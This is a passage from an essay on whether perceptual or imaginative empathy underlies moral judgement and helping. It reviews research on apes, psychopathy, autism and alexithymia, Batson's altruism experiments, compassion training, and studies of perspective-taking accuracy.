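The claim that other primates lack imaginative empathy is vague in the same way. Adriaense (2020) regards unclear definitions as one of the main obstacles to research on animal empathy, and mentions a review that found 43 definitions of empathy in research on humans alone.

Apes respond to each other's distress. In 1979 Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen described how chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo embraced and kissed the victims of fights, and researchers have since observed this consolation in many other groups. In 2025 Jake Brooker, Zanna Clay and colleagues reported that, among 90 apes in African sanctuaries, bonobos consoled one another about as often as chimpanzees did. Clay and de Waal had earlier found that young bonobos raised by their mothers consoled others more than orphans did. This fits Heyes's view that empathy depends on early care, though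 losing a mother could affect a young ape in many other ways.

Consolation doesn't require imagination. The victim is usually screaming in plain sight, so perceptual empathy or simple concern would be enough to prompt it. A bystander might also approach to calm a companion who could attack him next.

Research on what apes understand about others' minds is more relevant. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes a film in which a man looked for someone in an ape suit, who had hidden in one of two haystacks and then left unseen. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack before the man searched, 20 looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the person in the suit. In a second film, about a hidden object, 17 of 22 did the equivalent. Heyes suggested that movements and colours might have guided the apes' eyes. When the researchers replaced the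 actors with moving shapes, the effect disappeared, which counts against her explanation.

A follow-up in 2019 tested something closer to simulation. Apes first got to know a barrier that was either opaque or only looked opaque from a distance. They then watched a film in which a person was behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. The apes that had been unable to see through the barrier expected the person to search where the object had been, and the others did not. The apes seem to have used their own experience to work out what someone else could see. However, all these experiments measure where the apes look in advance, the method that has proved unreliable with toddlers.

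Newer work avoids this weakness. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to a hidden treat sooner and more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Krupenye described a pretend tea party with the bonobo Kanzi. An experimenter pretended to fill two cups from an empty jug and then pretended to empty one. Asked where the juice was, Kanzi chose the cup that was still "full" in about two thirds of the trials. Given a choice between real and pretend juice, he usually took the real juice, so he wasn't just mistaking the pretend juice for real. But Kanzi had grown up among people and learned to communicate with symbols, and other apes may not be able to follow pretense as he did.

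No ape in these experiments shared a feeling by imagining another's situation, so Charisi and colleagues could still be right about other primates. But some apes seem able to keep track of what another doesn't know, to use their own experience as a guide to another's, and to think about things that aren't there, so it is too early to conclude that they never combine these abilities. A fairer test would resemble the case of the bereaved colleague. An ape would see a rival steal a companion's hidden food, the companion would come back in good spirits, and observers would record whether the ape comforted her before she found out.

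## What psychopathy and autism show

To learn whether someone can become moral without one kind of empathy, philosophers have looked at conditions in which, according to many psychologists, one kind is weak and the other intact. They discuss psychopathy and autism most. Researchers could not test the question directly, because they would have to stop a child from developing one kind of empathy.

People with psychopathy tend to be callous, manipulative and impulsive. Clinicians usually assess them in prison with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which gives up to 40 points for traits and behaviours, including a lack of empathy. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that 1% to 4.5% of adults and 10% to 35% of prisoners have the condition. Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and experience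 their surroundings. Autistic people vary widely, and nothing about autism implies callousness.

*The anatomy of empathy* calls psychopathy "perhaps the archetypal empathy disorder". On the usual description, people with psychopathy can work out what others feel but don't share it, while autistic people share others' feelings but have trouble working them out. If this is right, the perceptual view predicts that people with psychopathy will have trouble with moral judgement and autistic people will not. The imaginative view predicts more trouble for autistic people. If moral judgement rests on neither kind of empathy, both groups could judge well.

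But the description uses psychologists' division of empathy into affective and cognitive, so it fits the three views only loosely. Many of the studies test whether people can name the emotion in a photographed face, which a person can do without sharing the emotion or imagining anything.

### How distress might stop an attack

Some animals stop attacking when their opponent gives a sign of submission, as when a dog bares its throat. In 1995 James Blair proposed that humans have a similar mechanism, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. Signs of distress such as a sad face or the sound of crying activate it. Suppose a boy hits another child to get a toy:

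1. The other child starts to cry.
2. The crying activates the mechanism, and the boy stops hitting.
3. He experiences this interruption as unpleasant.
4. After several such episodes, just thinking about hitting someone brings the unpleasant feeling back.
5. He comes to judge that hitting is wrong, whatever the rules say.

Blair suggested that psychopathy develops when this mechanism is missing or weak. A child without it could still learn that adults forbid hitting, but hitting would feel no worse to him than any other forbidden act. As an adult, he would have little to hold him back from violence when it was useful.

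The model resembles Hoffman's account of how guilt becomes attached to an act, except that no parent has to explain anything. It also requires less than perceptual empathy, because the boy's unpleasant feeling need not match the other child's, and he need not be aware of whose distress caused it. He doesn't have to imagine the other child's position either. If Blair is right, moral judgement grows from perceiving distress, as Misselhorn thinks, but not necessarily from sharing it.

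Step 5 is the weakest. The mechanism explains why causing distress feels bad, but a child needs something more, such as the rules in Nichols's theory, to distinguish wrongdoing from misfortune.

### Hitting and talking in class

According to Blair, children from the age of 39 months distinguish moral transgressions, such as hitting, from conventional ones. His model yields the testable prediction that people without the inhibition mechanism would not make this distinction, because to them hitting would be just another breach of the rules.

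In 1995 Blair compared ten patients with psychopathy in British high-security hospitals with ten patients without it. He told them short stories about children who did things such as hitting someone or talking in class, and asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Unlike the comparison group, the patients with psychopathy did not distinguish acts like hitting from acts like talking in class.

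The psychopathic patients made a different mistake from the one Blair had expected. They treated talking in class as no less serious than hitting, and said that both would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to show they had learned the rules, perhaps in the hope of being released, and couldn't tell moral rules from conventional ones. Neil Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* describes the explanation that people who don't empathise with victims fail to see that suffering is a reason not to harm someone, whatever an authority says. But a patient who could tell moral rules from conventional ones might also have condemned everything, to be on the safe side.

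Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 offenders how many of the acts on a list were moral transgressions, then asked them to decide which ones, so the offenders could not simply condemn everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did. Some subgroups of traits did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't know what is morally wrong.

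This study is much larger and better designed than Blair's, and it removes the main support for the claim that people need empathy to tell moral rules from conventional ones. It leaves open what kind of knowledge the offenders had, because someone can sort the acts correctly by knowing what other people consider moral. Deigh's amoral person, for example, knows the rules without seeing the point of them.

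*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that tried to separate the two by asking some participants whether they personally found various acts acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, by contrast, 102 students considered several moral dilemmas and said whether it was acceptable to harm someone for a greater benefit and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to do it but no more likely to call it acceptable. Few of these students would have come near a clinical threshold, so the result applies only indirectly to offenders. Among offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful connection between total psychopathy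 scores and moral decisions, though separate groups of traits predicted different decisions.

These studies favour the view that people can make moral judgements without empathy, provided that people with psychopathy lack it. Even a clear failure of moral judgement in psychopathy would not have shown that a lack of empathy caused it, because psychopathy also seems to weaken fear and guilt, and on Prinz's theory guilt is part of moral judgement.

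### Empathy on request

Whether people with psychopathy lack empathy may depend on whether they are asked to empathize. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while they watched clips of two hands. In some clips one hand caressed the other, and in others one hand hit the other or pushed it away. The men first simply watched the clips, then later watched them again with instructions to feel with the people in them. Finally, the researchers did similar things to the men's own hands to see which brain areas were active when the men had the experiences themselves.

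The offenders showed less activity in these areas than the other men when they simply watched the clips, but the difference was much smaller when they were trying to feel with the people in them. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* interprets the results as evidence that adults with psychopathy can represent others' feelings but don't do so without instruction. Yandell's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* quotes Keysers telling the BBC that they have "a switch to turn it on and off", which seems to be off by default.

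The perceptual view can explain this result fairly well, because the offenders had less passive resonance, and in everyday life nobody tells a person to empathise before he decides whether to hit someone. These men raise the same problem for the imaginative view as the skilled torturer does, since they could apparently imagine others' feelings and had still committed serious crimes. But the activity could also have risen because the men paid closer attention to the hands, without imagining anything.

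In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 men in a North American prison photographs of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door, and in harmless ones. The men imagined these things happening to themselves in some blocks of photographs and to someone else in others. The researchers compared the 37 men who had scored at least 30 on the checklist with the 40 who had scored 20 or less; the other 44 had scored in between.

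The anterior insula is one of the regions that respond both to one's own pain and to other people's. When the men imagined the injuries happening to themselves, it responded most strongly in the high scorers. When they imagined the injuries happening to someone else, it responded less in the high scorers than in the low scorers, and so did the amygdala, which helps to register threats and other people's fear. The ventral striatum, which is active when people expect a reward, responded more in the high scorers. Decety and colleagues suggest that some of these men may enjoy other people's distress, but they call the finding "intriguing" rather than conclusive, and activity in a region involved in reward doesn't establish enjoyment.

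The men saw the same sorts of photographs under both instructions, so high scorers could respond to signs of injury, but how strongly they did so depended on whose injury they took it to be. This is a problem for Blair's model if the missing mechanism is supposed to respond automatically to what a person sees, though the men saw limbs and did not see faces or hear cries. It also gives defenders of imaginative empathy a reason to insist on imagine-other, because a man who can vividly picture his own finger in the door may still be unmoved by the thought of another person's.

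Meffert's instruction to feel with someone in the clips seems closer to imagine-other than to imagine-self, yet it brought the offenders' responses nearer to normal. This may be because they followed it by picturing their own hands in the clip. Decety and colleagues think imagining oneself in pain could be a first step in therapy for some people with psychopathy, because it arouses a stronger response that they might learn to connect with what happens to others.

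Neither experiment should carry too much weight. In Decety's sample, the correlation between the checklist's interpersonal and emotional items and the insula's response to imagined others was −0.27, so the scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Other brain-scan studies give conflicting results. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* reports that in six of seven studies, people with more psychopathic traits had weaker brain responses to emotional faces. But in *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, scenes of violence produced stronger responses in the insula and cingulate of offenders with psychopathy. In *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, a study of women in prison, psychopathy scores were related to how activity in different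 regions varied together, but not to how active any region was.

### A lack of evidence for a lack of empathy

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues published a systematic review of research with the Hare checklist in 2025. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, they found 66 studies, with 5,711 participants, that tested empathy through emotion recognition or through questionnaires and similar tools. Only 182 of the 1,672 results in these studies, or 11%, were statistically significant.

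A real effect of psychopathy should appear more often in studies with the statistical power to detect it, but 11% of results were significant in the high-powered studies and 19% in the low-powered ones. This suggests that many of the positive findings are false alarms, perhaps because researchers tried several analyses and some came out significant. That could also explain why 11% of results were significant, when chance alone would produce about 5% if psychopathy made no difference.

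Larsen and colleagues could not calculate an average effect because about half the results were missing or incompletely reported. They counted significant results instead, which is a cruder method, and a test that finds no difference may just be a poor test. Many of the tests also measured only whether people recognise emotions. The review still makes it hard to treat people with psychopathy as a clear example of people who don't share others' feelings, though it doesn't prove that they share them normally. The checklist includes points for lacking empathy, so a clinician had already judged that most of these participants lacked it, and the tests mostly failed to confirm that impression.

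Questionnaires answered by a wider range of people give more familiar results. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, with 5,328 participants. Of the three traits, psychopathy had the strongest negative correlation with affective empathy, stronger than the −0.29 for Machiavellianism. Part of this correlation may arise because psychopathy and empathy questionnaires include questions about much the same thing. Someone who agrees that other people's problems don't bother him will tend to score high on psychopathy and low on empathy.

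Psychopathy also seems to impair perspective-taking, the ability it supposedly spares. Song and colleagues combined 142 results from 42 studies, with 7,463 participants, and found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse on theory-of-mind tasks. This was true for tasks about beliefs and tasks about feelings, and it remained true when the researchers counted only tasks that required participants to distinguish their own view from someone else's. The difference was larger for interpersonal and emotional traits, such as manipulation and callousness, than for impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour.

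*Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* reports almost the opposite division. Among these men, the interpersonal and emotional traits were associated with less concern for others, and the impulsive and antisocial traits with less perspective-taking. But the men described their own habits in a questionnaire, while Song's participants had to solve problems. A manipulative man may believe he often considers other people's points of view and still misjudge what they think.

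### Conscience without shared feeling

Autism entered this debate because autistic people seemed to be a counterexample to Hume. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Kennett starts from the common explanation that people with psychopathy are amoral because they lack empathy. Psychologists said autistic people lacked it too, yet autistic people don't seem amoral, and many are notably conscientious. So a lack of empathy can't be what makes people with psychopathy amoral.

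Kennett thinks that moral agency depends on "reverence for reason", which means being moved directly by the thought that something is a reason to act. Suppose an autistic man doesn't notice that his music annoys the woman next door. When she tells him that it keeps her awake, he starts turning it down every night. He does so because he accepts that her sleep matters as much as his own, without having caught her irritation or pictured her lying in bed. Many people with psychopathy, by contrast, disregard even reasons that concern only themselves. A man may ruin his chance of parole for a trivial theft. Kennett takes this as a sign that they lack concern for reasons in general, including moral ones.

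Experimental evidence supports her view that autistic people can judge morally by another route. In 1996 Blair gave his stories about hitting and talking in class to autistic children, some of whom failed tests like the one about Sally's marble. Even those children distinguished moral from conventional transgressions. This is strong evidence that a child can make basic moral judgements without being good at perspective-taking, which counts against the simplest form of the imaginative view. But Blair didn't take the result as support for Kant, because on his model the children only needed to find other people's distress unpleasant.

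Kennett's argument depends on the premise that autistic people lack empathy, and some philosophers have drawn much harsher conclusions from that premise. According to Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), Deborah Barnbaum argues that autistic people lack moral capacity altogether, which would put them outside the moral community, and Nathan Stout argues that they struggle with the finer points of moral judgement. The post argues that the evidence for an empathy deficit is shaky and rests on prejudiced assumptions. Barnbaum's conclusion is also implausible because autistic people keep promises, object to injustice and feel guilty, and a theory that counts none of this as moral would have to explain why.

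Slote also denies the premise and suggests that some autistic people can empathise even though they miss certain social cues. If he is right, the man with the music may have felt bad for his neighbour as soon as he knew that she couldn't sleep. He could also have been concerned for her without sharing her feelings or revering reason. To decide between these explanations, we need to know what autistic people feel when others suffer.

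### Trouble reading one's own feelings

People with alexithymia find it hard to identify and describe their own emotions. A woman with it may notice that her stomach is tight but be unable to tell whether she is anxious, angry or just hungry. According to *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, alexithymia rarely affects more than 5% of the general population but affects about half of autistic people.

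This difference could make autistic people seem less empathic as a group even if autism had no effect on empathy. Suppose that people without alexithymia score 50 on average on a test of affective empathy and people with it score 40, whether or not they are autistic. Autistic people, half of whom have alexithymia, would then average 45, and other people 49.5. A researcher who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that autism reduces empathy.

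In 2010 Geoffrey Bird, Tania Singer and colleagues tested this with a version of the experiment in which volunteers learned that a loved one was in pain. The more alexithymia the volunteers had, the weaker the response in their insula, and autism made no further difference. Several later studies have found that autistic people are about as empathic as others once researchers control for alexithymia. But *Neural Heterogeneity Underlying Behavioral Equivalence* mentions studies in which people with more autistic traits had less empathy even after such controls.

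If the alexithymia explanation is even roughly right, about half of autistic people have no special difficulty in sharing feelings, so Kennett cannot use autistic people as a group to show what morality is like without shared feelings. The role of alexithymia doesn't favour either perceptual or imaginative empathy, because both suffer if a person can't tell what she is feeling. Simulation theorists can easily explain why imaginative empathy suffers, since someone who uses her own feelings as a model of another person's has to be able to identify her own.

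A 2015 study by Rebecca Brewer, Bird and colleagues restores some support for Kennett's conclusion. They matched autistic and non-autistic people for alexithymia and asked how acceptable it would be to say things that would frighten, anger or sadden someone. Among the non-autistic participants, alexithymia predicted these judgements, which suggests that they normally relied on their feelings. Among the autistic participants it did not, so they seem to have judged in some other way, perhaps by applying rules. Being autistic did not by itself predict how acceptable people found the statements. It seems that feelings can guide moral judgement in some people while others reach similar verdicts without them. Misselhorn and Kauppinen both allow for this, but Hume and Slote would find it harder to accept.

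### Misunderstanding in both directions

Alexithymia is a trait of one person, but empathy involves two. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he called the double empathy problem, and that psychologists have blamed only autistic people. Suppose an autistic woman tells a colleague, in a flat voice and without looking at him, that her friend has died. He may conclude that she isn't grieving. When he remarks that she looks tired, she may not realise that he means to offer help. A psychologist who tests only whether she understands him will miss his failure to understand her.

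There is some evidence that non-autistic people have difficulty reading autistic people's reactions. In 2016 Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues showed non-autistic participants short videos of people reacting to something a researcher had said or done, and asked them to guess what it was. They generally guessed less accurately when the person in the video was autistic.

Evidence that autistic people understand each other better than they understand others is weaker. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 72 adults pass a story along chains of eight people. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more. In 2025 Crompton's group reported a larger study, with 311 people, in which mixed chains did as well as the others. Both studies contradict the idea that autistic people are poor communicators, but the second is no evidence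 that the two groups have special difficulty understanding each other. Both also tested how well people remember a story, which has little to do with sharing a feeling.

Milton's point matters for the imaginative view because the colleague is projecting. He imagines that if he were grieving, he would cry. Like the surgeon who pities his deaf patient, he can correct this only by finding out what grief is like for her. Perceptual empathy can't help him, since the signs he knows how to respond to are missing. Once he knew that her friend had died, a principle of helping people in mourning would at least apply to her whether or not she looked sad.

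### Whether the two conditions are opposites

*Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* repeats the familiar contrast, with affective empathy often intact in autism and reduced in psychopathy, but notes that the patterns are inconsistent and cites Larsen's review. The contrast doesn't hold as a general rule. On average, people with more psychopathic traits are worse at perspective-taking, and it is uncertain how much less they share others' feelings. Autistic people vary so much in both perspective-taking and sharing feelings that their diagnosis doesn't predict either well.

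Psychopathy and autism may be alike in how the brain responds to other people's experiences. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that in autism, too, this response can be fairly normal when researchers ask for empathy and weaker when they don't. The reasons could be quite different. For example, an autistic person may not be looking at the face that shows the feeling, while a person with psychopathy may see it and not care.

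*Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* directly compares offenders with psychopathic traits and autistic participants. Both groups showed weaker activity than controls in the brain areas that mirror other people's expressions. The reduction was smaller in the autistic group and occurred mainly in response to laughter and disgusted faces. The offenders' responses were weaker to every kind of expression tested except the sound of crying. Under Blair's model, crying is the signal they should be most likely to miss.

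## Which kind leads people to help

Many of the offenders in the psychopathy studies could tell which acts were morally wrong, yet they had committed serious crimes. People can also judge rightly and fail to help, as when a commuter sees a man collapse on a station platform, thinks that somebody ought to help him, and gets on her train. A toddler who hands a crying friend a teddy bear helps without, as far as anyone knows, making a moral judgement. So even if people can judge without either kind of empathy, they may need one of them to be moved to help.

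Misselhorn argues that empathic pain disposes people to help. But an observer can't easily tell why someone helped. A woman who gives money to a beggar may want him to eat, or she may want to stop feeling bad. Batson designed a series of experiments to tell these motives apart.

### Help or leave

Batson's idea was to give people an easy way to leave. Someone who only wants to end her own discomfort will choose the easiest way to do it, so she will leave if she can. But if she wants the other person to be better off, leaving achieves nothing, because that person goes on suffering.

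In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, 44 female students watched a young woman called Elaine on what they believed was a live video link. Elaine seemed to be getting electric shocks and finding them hard to bear. People tend to feel more concern for someone similar to them, so the researchers told half the students that Elaine's values and interests were like their own and the other half that they were not. They also told some students that they could leave after two rounds of shocks, and others that they would have to watch to the end. Then they asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. The table shows how many agreed.

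| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Elaine was unlike them | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Thought Elaine was like them | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The students who thought Elaine was unlike them mostly helped if they would otherwise have had to watch her, and mostly left if they could, as people do when they want to relieve their own distress. The students who thought she was like them helped about equally often either way. Batson uses "empathy" here to mean concern.

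The groups were tiny, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Batson's further experiments also counted against other selfish explanations, such as that people help to avoid guilt or to feel good. Defenders of egoism have replied that someone who feels concern may expect bad memories if she walks away, so leaving would not end her distress. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt concern still tended to help. No experiment could exclude every selfish motive, but egoists now need a new explanation for each result, while the hypothesis that people sometimes care about others explains them all.

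We can learn less from the experiment about the two kinds of empathy. Every student saw the same signs of Elaine's pain, yet only two of the eleven who thought she was different from them and were free to leave chose to help. So seeing distress isn't enough to make people help. But these students may have felt less of her pain, since neural resonance is weaker towards people who seem distant. If so, their leaving doesn't count against perceptual empathy. The experiment doesn't support imaginative empathy in particular either, because the researchers varied how similar Elaine seemed, not what the students imagined.

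### Imagining her and imagining oneself

In 1997 Batson, Shannon Early and Giovanni Salvarani had sixty students listen to what they believed was a radio interview with a young woman in serious need. The researchers asked a third of the students to stay objective, a third to imagine how the woman felt, and a third to imagine how they themselves would feel in her situation. Afterwards the students rated their own emotions.

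Students who imagined her feelings (imagine-other) felt mainly concern for her. Those who imagined themselves in her situation (imagine-self) felt slightly more concern, though with 20 students in each group the difference could easily be chance. They also felt personal distress, meaning that they were upset on their own account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2007 study by Lamm, Batson and Decety also found that imagine-other produced mainly concern, while imagine-self produced both concern and personal distress.

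The 1997 experiment measured what students felt but not what they did. Batson inferred from his escape studies that people in distress would want relief for themselves and might leave if they could. This is reasonable, but these students felt distress and empathic concern at once, and the experiment doesn't show which would have had more influence on what they did.

Heidi Maibom goes further and argues, according to Vanderhoek, that empathising causes personal distress, which turns people's attention inward and stops them from appreciating what the other person is going through. The 1997 results support this for imagine-self but give little support for imagine-other, the only form of perspective-taking that Vanderhoek counts as empathy.

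Imagining oneself in another's place can still make people fairer. In *As you would have them do unto you*, Batson, Lishner and colleagues let participants assign two tasks, one clearly more attractive, to themselves and a stranger. Imagining themselves in the stranger's place did little to change their choices, while imagining the stranger's feelings made them more willing to give the stranger the better task. In a second experiment, participants were set to receive a large reward while the stranger got nothing, but they could switch to equal, moderate rewards for both. This time, imagining themselves in the stranger's place led more of them to choose the equal rewards.

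A likely reason is that in the first experiment the stranger's position was the same as the participant's. Both wanted the good task, so a participant who imagined being the stranger learned only how much she wanted it herself. In the second experiment, a participant who did this learned what it would be like to get nothing. Hare's driver, who imagines being the cyclist whose bicycle is in his way, is more like a participant in the second experiment. Imagining oneself in another person's place seems to work best for people who are better off than the person they imagine being.

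### Concern without instructions

For decades, psychologists treated people told to imagine a victim's feelings as the "high empathy" group and people told to stay objective as the "low empathy" group. A difference between the two could mean that imagining raises concern, or that trying to be objective suppresses it. To find out which, researchers need a third group that gets no instructions.

In 2020 William McAuliffe and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 177 comparisons from 85 papers, some of which included such a group. In nearly all of them, participants rated how compassionate, tender or sympathetic they felt towards someone in distress. The table gives the average differences in concern, in standard deviations.

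| Comparison | Number of results | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other against staying objective | 107 | 0.68 |
| Imagine-self against staying objective | 17 | 0.56 |
| No instructions against staying objective | 13 | 0.45 |
| Imagine-other against imagine-self | 19 | 0.12 |
| Imagine-other against no instructions | 18 | 0.08 |

The last difference is not reliably above zero. People who get no instructions feel about as much concern as people who try to imagine the victim's feelings, and trying to be objective lowers that concern. Batson's "low empathy" groups were apparently holding back a response that most people have anyway.

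The figure of 0.68 is probably too high. Of those 107 results, 84% were statistically significant, but only 40% came from studies large enough to detect the effect dependably, which suggests that some non-significant results went unreported. The researchers corrected for this in several ways and got estimates from 0.05 upwards. They think a medium-sized effect is most likely, partly because the comparisons with less sign of bias also suggest one.

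Newer experiments also found that telling people to imagine a victim's feelings raises their concern little, if at all. In a preregistered 2018 study, McAuliffe and another group of colleagues tested over 150 people in each condition. On a scale from 1 to 7, self-rated concern averaged 5.67 among people given no instructions and 5.07 among those told to stay objective. Instructions to imagine the victim's feelings raised concern by only about 0.19 standard deviations compared with no instructions. In two experiments by Ministero and colleagues from the same year, people given the imagine-other instruction reported slightly less concern than people given no instructions, though the differences could have been due to chance.

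Imagination may still contribute. People given no instructions may have imagined the victim's feelings anyway, and the instruction to be objective may have worked by preventing this. It is also doubtful that perceptual empathy produced the concern, because in 102 of the 177 comparisons participants only read about the victim, without seeing a face or hearing a voice. Their concern must have come from imagination, from memories that the words called up, or from understanding that someone was in trouble.

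These studies mostly tested students, who usually learned about a single person in need and could feel concern without giving anything up. Other research suggests that people avoid feeling concern when helping would require a large sacrifice. The commuter on the platform may have avoided looking at the man for long for the same reason.

### Practice in sharing pain and practice in compassion

Longer training might raise people's concern even if a sentence of instructions can't. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* summarises a study in which Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues trained people first to share others' suffering and then to feel compassion for them. Twenty-five women with no experience of meditation took a six-hour course in empathy, practised at home, and later took a six-hour course in compassion. Another 28 women took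 two courses in memory techniques instead. The researchers showed the women videos of people, some in distress, and measured the women's feelings and brain activity.

After the empathy course, the women felt more empathy and more negative emotion. Activity increased in the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, as in the studies of empathy for pain. After the compassion course, their positive feelings increased, and their negative emotion fell back toward its earlier level. Activity increased in other areas, including the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which is behind the forehead.

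A woman who feels warmth while watching someone suffer is feeling concern rather than empathy. The study is therefore good evidence that people can strengthen concern without making themselves more miserable. It is weaker evidence that compassion training reverses the effects of sharing pain, because all 25 women took the courses in the same order and the researchers did not assign them to the groups at random. Women who practised more at home also did not change more, which is surprising if the practice caused the change.

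Klimecki's group measured feelings and brain activity, so their study can't show which training would have led people to help more. In an earlier study, Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer did measure helping. They gave 27 women a day of compassion training and 32 others a day of memory training, and the compassion group then helped strangers more in a computer game. But no group in that study practised sharing others' pain, so neither study shows whether such practice makes people help less or just makes them feel worse while helping.

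*A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* traces this line of research back to comparisons between novices and Buddhist monks who had meditated for years. The monks may have been unusual before they began meditating, so randomised trials are more informative. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 57 people to three groups. One followed a four-week course of compassion meditation on a smartphone. Another took a placebo presented as oxytocin, a hormone supposed to increase compassion. The third became more familiar with the people whose suffering they would hear about. The course strengthened responses in the medial orbitofrontal cortex more than familiarity did, but Ashar and colleagues concluded that placebo effects partly explained the change, so merely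 expecting to become more compassionate may have an effect.

Training people to care also doesn't seem to make them better at understanding others. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reports a randomised trial of app-based training in which some participants did exercises in pairs and others practised mindfulness. Compassion for other people increased by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations on questionnaires, and participants showed more empathy and compassion in a separate task, but their theory of mind scores on that task did not change.

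### Knowing what would help

A person who wants to help can still do the wrong thing, like the toddler who fetched his own mother for a crying friend. Putting yourself in someone's place seems an obvious way to learn what they need. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described several tests of understanding other people to 336 members of the public. About two thirds expected people to do better if they tried to adopt the other person's perspective.

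The researchers then ran 15 experiments in which participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, told real smiles from fake ones, or guessed who was lying. Those who tried to imagine the stranger's perspective did slightly worse than those given no special instructions, by 0.26 standard deviations overall, though few of the individual results were reliable. Copying the other person's expression didn't improve accuracy, and in one experiment people who consulted their own feelings did worse. In nine more experiments, many of them with friends, couples or spouses, imagining the other person's perspective again brought no consistent benefit.

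The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. The rest used any strategy they liked.

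| | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Those who asked did much better, but only on the statements they had asked about. Those who imagined their partner's day were further off on average than those who used their own strategy. All the groups greatly overestimated how many they had right, and people's confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

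The gain from asking is unsurprising, because it is easy to predict someone's opinions after asking for them. The more important result is that five minutes of imagining added nothing, even for people who had been together for ten years on average. That makes sense if imagination can only rearrange what a person already knows. But the predictors without special instructions may have been imagining their partners' views too, and an opinion on a consumer survey is very different from grief or pain. The experiments show that a deliberate effort to imagine doesn't generally improve on what people do anyway, but they leave open whether people could do as well without any imagination.

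Imagining did make people less self-centred in a false-belief test like the one about Sally's marble. *Through a looking glass darkly* suggests that perspective-taking improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and that asking is the most widely effective method. So the surgeon who pities his contented deaf patient has a further reason to ask her about her life. He could not ask a baby or an unconscious patient, and would have to rely on signs and general knowledge.

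### From distress to help

Suppose a trainee nurse has to change the dressing on a badly burned arm. The patient groans, and the trainee feels a pang. She could be gentler with the bandage or find an excuse to leave the room.

Whether an observer helps depends partly on whether she takes the pain to be the other person's, since contagion alone gives her no reason to stay. Robert Cialdini and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think people in Batson's experiments helped because they felt at one with the person in need, which partly dissolved the boundary between self and other. But a student who literally took Elaine's shocks to be her own would have had no reason to offer to change places. At most, then, a feeling of oneness makes another person's good seem as important as one's own, and that still requires knowing which of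 the two is in trouble.

The nurse must also control her own feelings. If she pictures the burn on her own arm, as in imagine-self, she may become too upset to work. Results from the compassion course suggest that people can learn to replace some of this distress with warmth, though the evidence so far comes from small groups.

The nurse also has to care about the patient already, at least a little. Most of the students who thought Elaine was unlike them saw her suffer and left. A nurse who despised her patient might feel the same pang but only be irritated by his groaning.

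Perceptual empathy, strictly defined, includes a dim awareness that the pain belongs to someone else, but it doesn't regulate the feeling or guarantee concern. Sharing pain may still add to the motive to help. In the Vienna study by Hartmann and colleagues, people who had taken a placebo painkiller put less physical effort into sparing someone else electric shocks than the control group did. Across both groups, those who found the other person's pain more unpleasant chose to help more often. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Jordan and colleagues in which a tendency to share feelings was not associated with more generous behaviour, while perspective-taking and concern were. These results are compatible if sharing someone's pain moves people to act in the moment, but a general tendency to share feelings doesn't make them more generous.

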